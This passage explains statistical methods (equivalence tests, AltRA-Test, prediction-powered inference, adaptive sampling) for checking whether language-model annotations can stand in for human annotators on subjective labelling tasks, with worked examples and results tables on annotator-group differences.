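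Calderon and colleagues prove that, because of how the test defines a good annotator, a model that always gives the majority label would do at least as well as each annotator on every text. For subjective tasks, they suggest giving more weight to annotators from minority groups, or to texts that a single annotator flags as hateful. Researchers who do this have to decide in advance whose labels should count for more.

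### Testing for equivalence

Unlike the alternative annotator test, an equivalence test penalises a model for agreeing with people too much. It checks that replacing a person with the model neither lowers nor raises agreement by more than a set margin.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* describes such a test. The researchers replace each annotator in turn with the model and compare the average alpha of these mixed groups with the alpha of the original group. They repeat this on many random samples of the texts. Two significance tests, one for the lower limit and one for the upper, check whether the difference falls within a set margin. The margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two groups of people who labelled the same items, so it reflects how much human groups normally vary.

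In the example with half the texts unanimous, replacing A, B or C with the model leaves alpha at 0.40, because the model gives the same labels they do. Replacing D or E raises it to 0.60. The average is 0.48, so a test with a margin of 0.05 would reject the model for making the group too uniform. But a model that always sided with D and E on the split texts would leave alpha at exactly 0.40 and pass, so passing doesn't show whose views the model shares.

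The researchers tested GPT-4o mini on 100 movies that people had rated and 100 statements about Covid-19 that people had judged for truthfulness:

| | Movie ratings | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha among people | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Average alpha with the model in place of one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Average alpha with random labels in place of one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
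| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Result for the model | Equivalent (p = 0.004) | Not shown to be equivalent (p = 0.155) |

The researchers conclude that models can more easily replace people in rating preferences than in checking facts. The truthfulness result only weakly supports this, because alpha barely changed when the model replaced a person, and failing an equivalence test does not establish a difference.

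The group of 43 was also too large for a sensitive test, because one annotator has little effect on alpha in a large group. Even random labels lowered alpha by 0.008 on average, well within the margin of 0.034.

### Testing each group separately

Both tests require a record of which annotator gave which label, and the alternative annotator test works best with at least 30 texts per person. Many crowdsourced datasets don't meet these requirements. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test without them. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label and compares alpha before and after. The model passes if disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of these draws. For example, if alpha among people is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and can rise to almost 0.66, so alpha can fall to about 0.34.

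The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt to reason step by step, 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. The share rose to 47% when each model could use its best prompt, although trying up to five prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. With the step-by-step prompt, every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus or on a dataset about persuasiveness.

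In a check on images with known correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that matched or beat human accuracy passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This supports the test, but it doesn't show what a pass means when people legitimately disagree. In simulations with two groups of annotators who held different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated.

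Omar and colleagues therefore recommend running the test within each group if the model's labels need to represent every group. Suppose a third person joined D and E and always agreed with them. Replacing one of the three with the model that agrees with A, B and C would lower the group's alpha from 1.00 to 0.33, so the model would clearly fail.

The researchers applied this to 13 demographic groups of annotators in DICES-350, a dataset of chatbot safety ratings. Four models passed when all the annotators were pooled: Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. Only Gemma passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latino annotators. These three failures aren't independent evidence, because the models were compared with the same people's labels. But they show that a model can pass on the whole pool and still fail in one group.

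A pass also means little when human annotators hardly agree. In simulations, models that answered at random began to pass when the annotators' alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Often researchers don't need the right label for every text. They want to know what share of a collection people would find offensive, or whether that share differs between groups. A method called prediction-powered inference combines model labels for the whole collection with human labels for a random sample:

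corrected average = model's average for all texts + (human average − model's average for the sample)

Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments, and people from two groups each label the same random sample of 200:

| Share labelled offensive | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, all comments | 30% | 30% |
| Model, sample | 32% | 32% |
| People, sample | 42% | 28% |
| Correction | +10 points | −4 points |
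| Corrected average | 40% | 26% |

The model's labels alone would give 30% for both groups and miss the 14-point difference between them. The human labels alone would give 42% and 28%. Both are probably slightly too high, because the sample happens to contain a higher share of comments that the model flags than the whole collection (32% compared with 30%). The correction removes this two-point excess as well as the model's bias.

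*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for samples of any size. The paper's formula for its variance, in simpler notation, is:

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*d* − *g*²)/*m*

*p* is the share of all *n* texts that the model flags. In the human sample of *m* texts, *d* is the share on which the model and people give different labels, and *g* is the difference between their average labels. When *n* is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second part.

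For group 1, *g* is 0.10. If the model and people differ on 20% of the sample, the corrected average has a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 points for the 200 human labels alone. The model's 10,000 labels add about as much precision as 50 more human labels would. If they differ on 10% of the sample, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, which is as precise as more than 500 human labels. If they differ on 30%, the corrected average is less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the model's labels less weight when they are poor.

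*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between human and model labels (a correlation of about 0.63), which makes the human sample as informative as one about 1.5 times as large. At a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size would increase by at most 10%. Model labels therefore save the least human work on the tasks where models differ most from people.

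The people who label the sample must not see the model's suggestions. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people accepted most of the suggestions they saw. If the people labelling the sample did the same, the measured bias would be too small. The sample must also be random, or the researcher must know how likely each text was to enter it.

Researchers who compare groups of texts need a separate correction for each group. In the earlier example of two forums, people considered 20% of the comments in each forum toxic, while the model flagged 24% in forum A and 32% in forum B. Subtracting 4 points from forum A's estimate and 12 from forum B's would bring both to 20%. Subtracting the average error of 8 points from both would give 16% and 24%, leaving the false 8-point difference between the forums unchanged.

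This method corrects averages but not individual labels, so a classifier trained on those labels would still learn the model's errors. Related methods correct other statistics, such as regression coefficients.

### Collecting more labels where the model is least accurate

A random sample may include very few people from a small group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) addresses this with Perspective-Driven Inference, a method that aims to estimate a separate average for each group without assuming that any text has one correct label.

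The method starts with human labels from randomly chosen pairs of a text and an annotator. A small statistical model learns from these how the language model's error depends on the annotator's gender, race, age and education. The method then collects more labels from people for whom it predicts larger errors, and updates its predictions after each batch. To keep this extra sampling from distorting the results, the final estimate weights each label by 1 divided by its chance of selection. If older people's labels had a 40% chance of selection and younger people's had a 20% chance, each older person's label would count 2.5 times and each younger person's 5 times.

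The researchers tested this on 1,000 politeness labels and 1,000 offensiveness labels from POPQUORN, using GPT-5.2, and on 999 sarcasm labels, using GPT-OSS 120B. In each of 20 trials, they used 200 of the human labels and compared the estimates with the averages from the full set. The table shows errors in percentage points, with the best of three prompts in each row for the uncorrected model:

| | Politeness | Offensiveness | Sarcasm |
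|---|---|---|---|
| Group with the largest model error | Aged 50 or over | Aged 50 or over | Black annotators |
| Labels from that group: random sampling | 9 | 22 | 23 |
| Labels from that group: adaptive sampling | 12 | 26 | 32 |
| Error for that group: uncorrected model | 11.5 | 24.5 | 8.6 |
| Error for that group: random sampling | 13.6 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Error for that group: adaptive sampling | 11.2 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
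| Average error across groups: uncorrected model | 7.0 | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| Average error across groups: random sampling | 6.4 | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| Average error across groups: adaptive sampling | 7.1 | 6.0 | 9.5 |

On the offensiveness task, nearly all the improvement comes from the correction. It reduced the error for people aged 50 or over from 24.5 points to 5.6, and adaptive sampling reduced it by only another 0.4 points. Compared with random sampling, adaptive sampling reduced the error for the group with the largest model error on all three tasks but increased the average error across groups. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore present it as a way to help particular groups, not as a better method overall.

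On politeness, correction with random sampling made the model's estimate for older people worse. This isn't surprising, since the correction relied on about nine of their labels. The target was also rough, because the full set contained only about 46 labels from this age group.

Correction also made estimates of uncertainty more accurate. The researchers tested eight models with three prompts each on both POPQUORN tasks. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true average about 95% of the time, but intervals based only on model labels did so at most 73% of the time, with a median of 9% for offensiveness. Thousands of model labels can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. On the same tasks, corrected intervals from GPT-5.2's labels contained the true averages 93% to 95% of the time.

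Adaptive sampling only helps if the model's error rate differs between groups. The researchers found no clear differences on a dataset of irony or on one of hate speech about Brexit, so they didn't run the method on either. Three Muslim immigrants and three other people had labelled the Brexit tweets, and one group called 21% of them hateful while the other called 5% hateful. Correction can still be essential in such a case, because a model that is wrong equally often for both groups can flag too few tweets by one group's standard and too many by the other's.

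### Choosing a check that fits the purpose

The right check depends on what the researcher wants the labels to represent:

| What the labels should represent | Example | What to do before relying on a model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, applied consistently | Which posts break a written policy | Test the model against at least three trained people who use the same rule |
| A population's average | What share of comments women find offensive | Correct the model's average with a random sample of women's labels |
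| A range of judgements | How readers divide over each joke | Compare label distributions on texts that many people have labelled |
| Affected people's own say | What disabled users want a policy to forbid | Ask them, however accurate the model is |

If the task has a single rule, the researcher should first check that people can apply it consistently. If agreement between annotators (alpha) is below about 0.2, clarifying the codebook is more urgent than testing whether a model can replace them. A model that passes the test may still lean towards one label on ambiguous texts, so the researcher should also compare how often people and the model use each label. If several readings remain defensible, the researcher can count all the ambiguous texts as "yes" and then all of them as "no" to see how much the result changes.

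To estimate a group's average label, a researcher needs human labels from every group being compared, and enough of them for the required precision, but doesn't need a replacement test. A researcher who can't afford these labels can use a model's prediction of a group's average as a rough first estimate, but can't tell how far off it is without human labels.

If a researcher wants to know the range of judgements, the check depends on whether they need it for the whole collection or for each text. For the whole collection, the same correction works for the share of each rating. For individual texts, the researcher can collect at least 20 human labels for each text in a random sample and compare them with the percentages the model predicts, using a second human panel as the baseline. If different groups' views matter, the researcher has to make this comparison within each group.

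When labelling is meant to **give affected people a say**, a model can't replace them, however accurately it predicts their labels. Suppose a platform is drafting rules on insults to disabled people, and a model can predict exactly how disabled users would label every comment. The platform would know which comments they find insulting, but they would have had no part in the decision. An accurate opinion poll doesn't replace an election for much the same reason. If the platform asked disabled users directly, they could also object to the question, describe abuse that the available labels leave out, or change their minds after hearing from each other.

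Hiring human annotators doesn't automatically give people a say, though, since a crowd worker who labels 200 comments "toxic" or "harmless" has little influence over the policy. Participation also takes time and can mean reading abuse aimed at one's own group. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that adaptive sampling puts more of this work on groups that are often already marginalised, and say that researchers should tell participants this and pay them accordingly. One way to reduce the burden is to let affected people set the rules and decide contested cases, while a model labels the routine ones and people regularly check a random sample of its labels.
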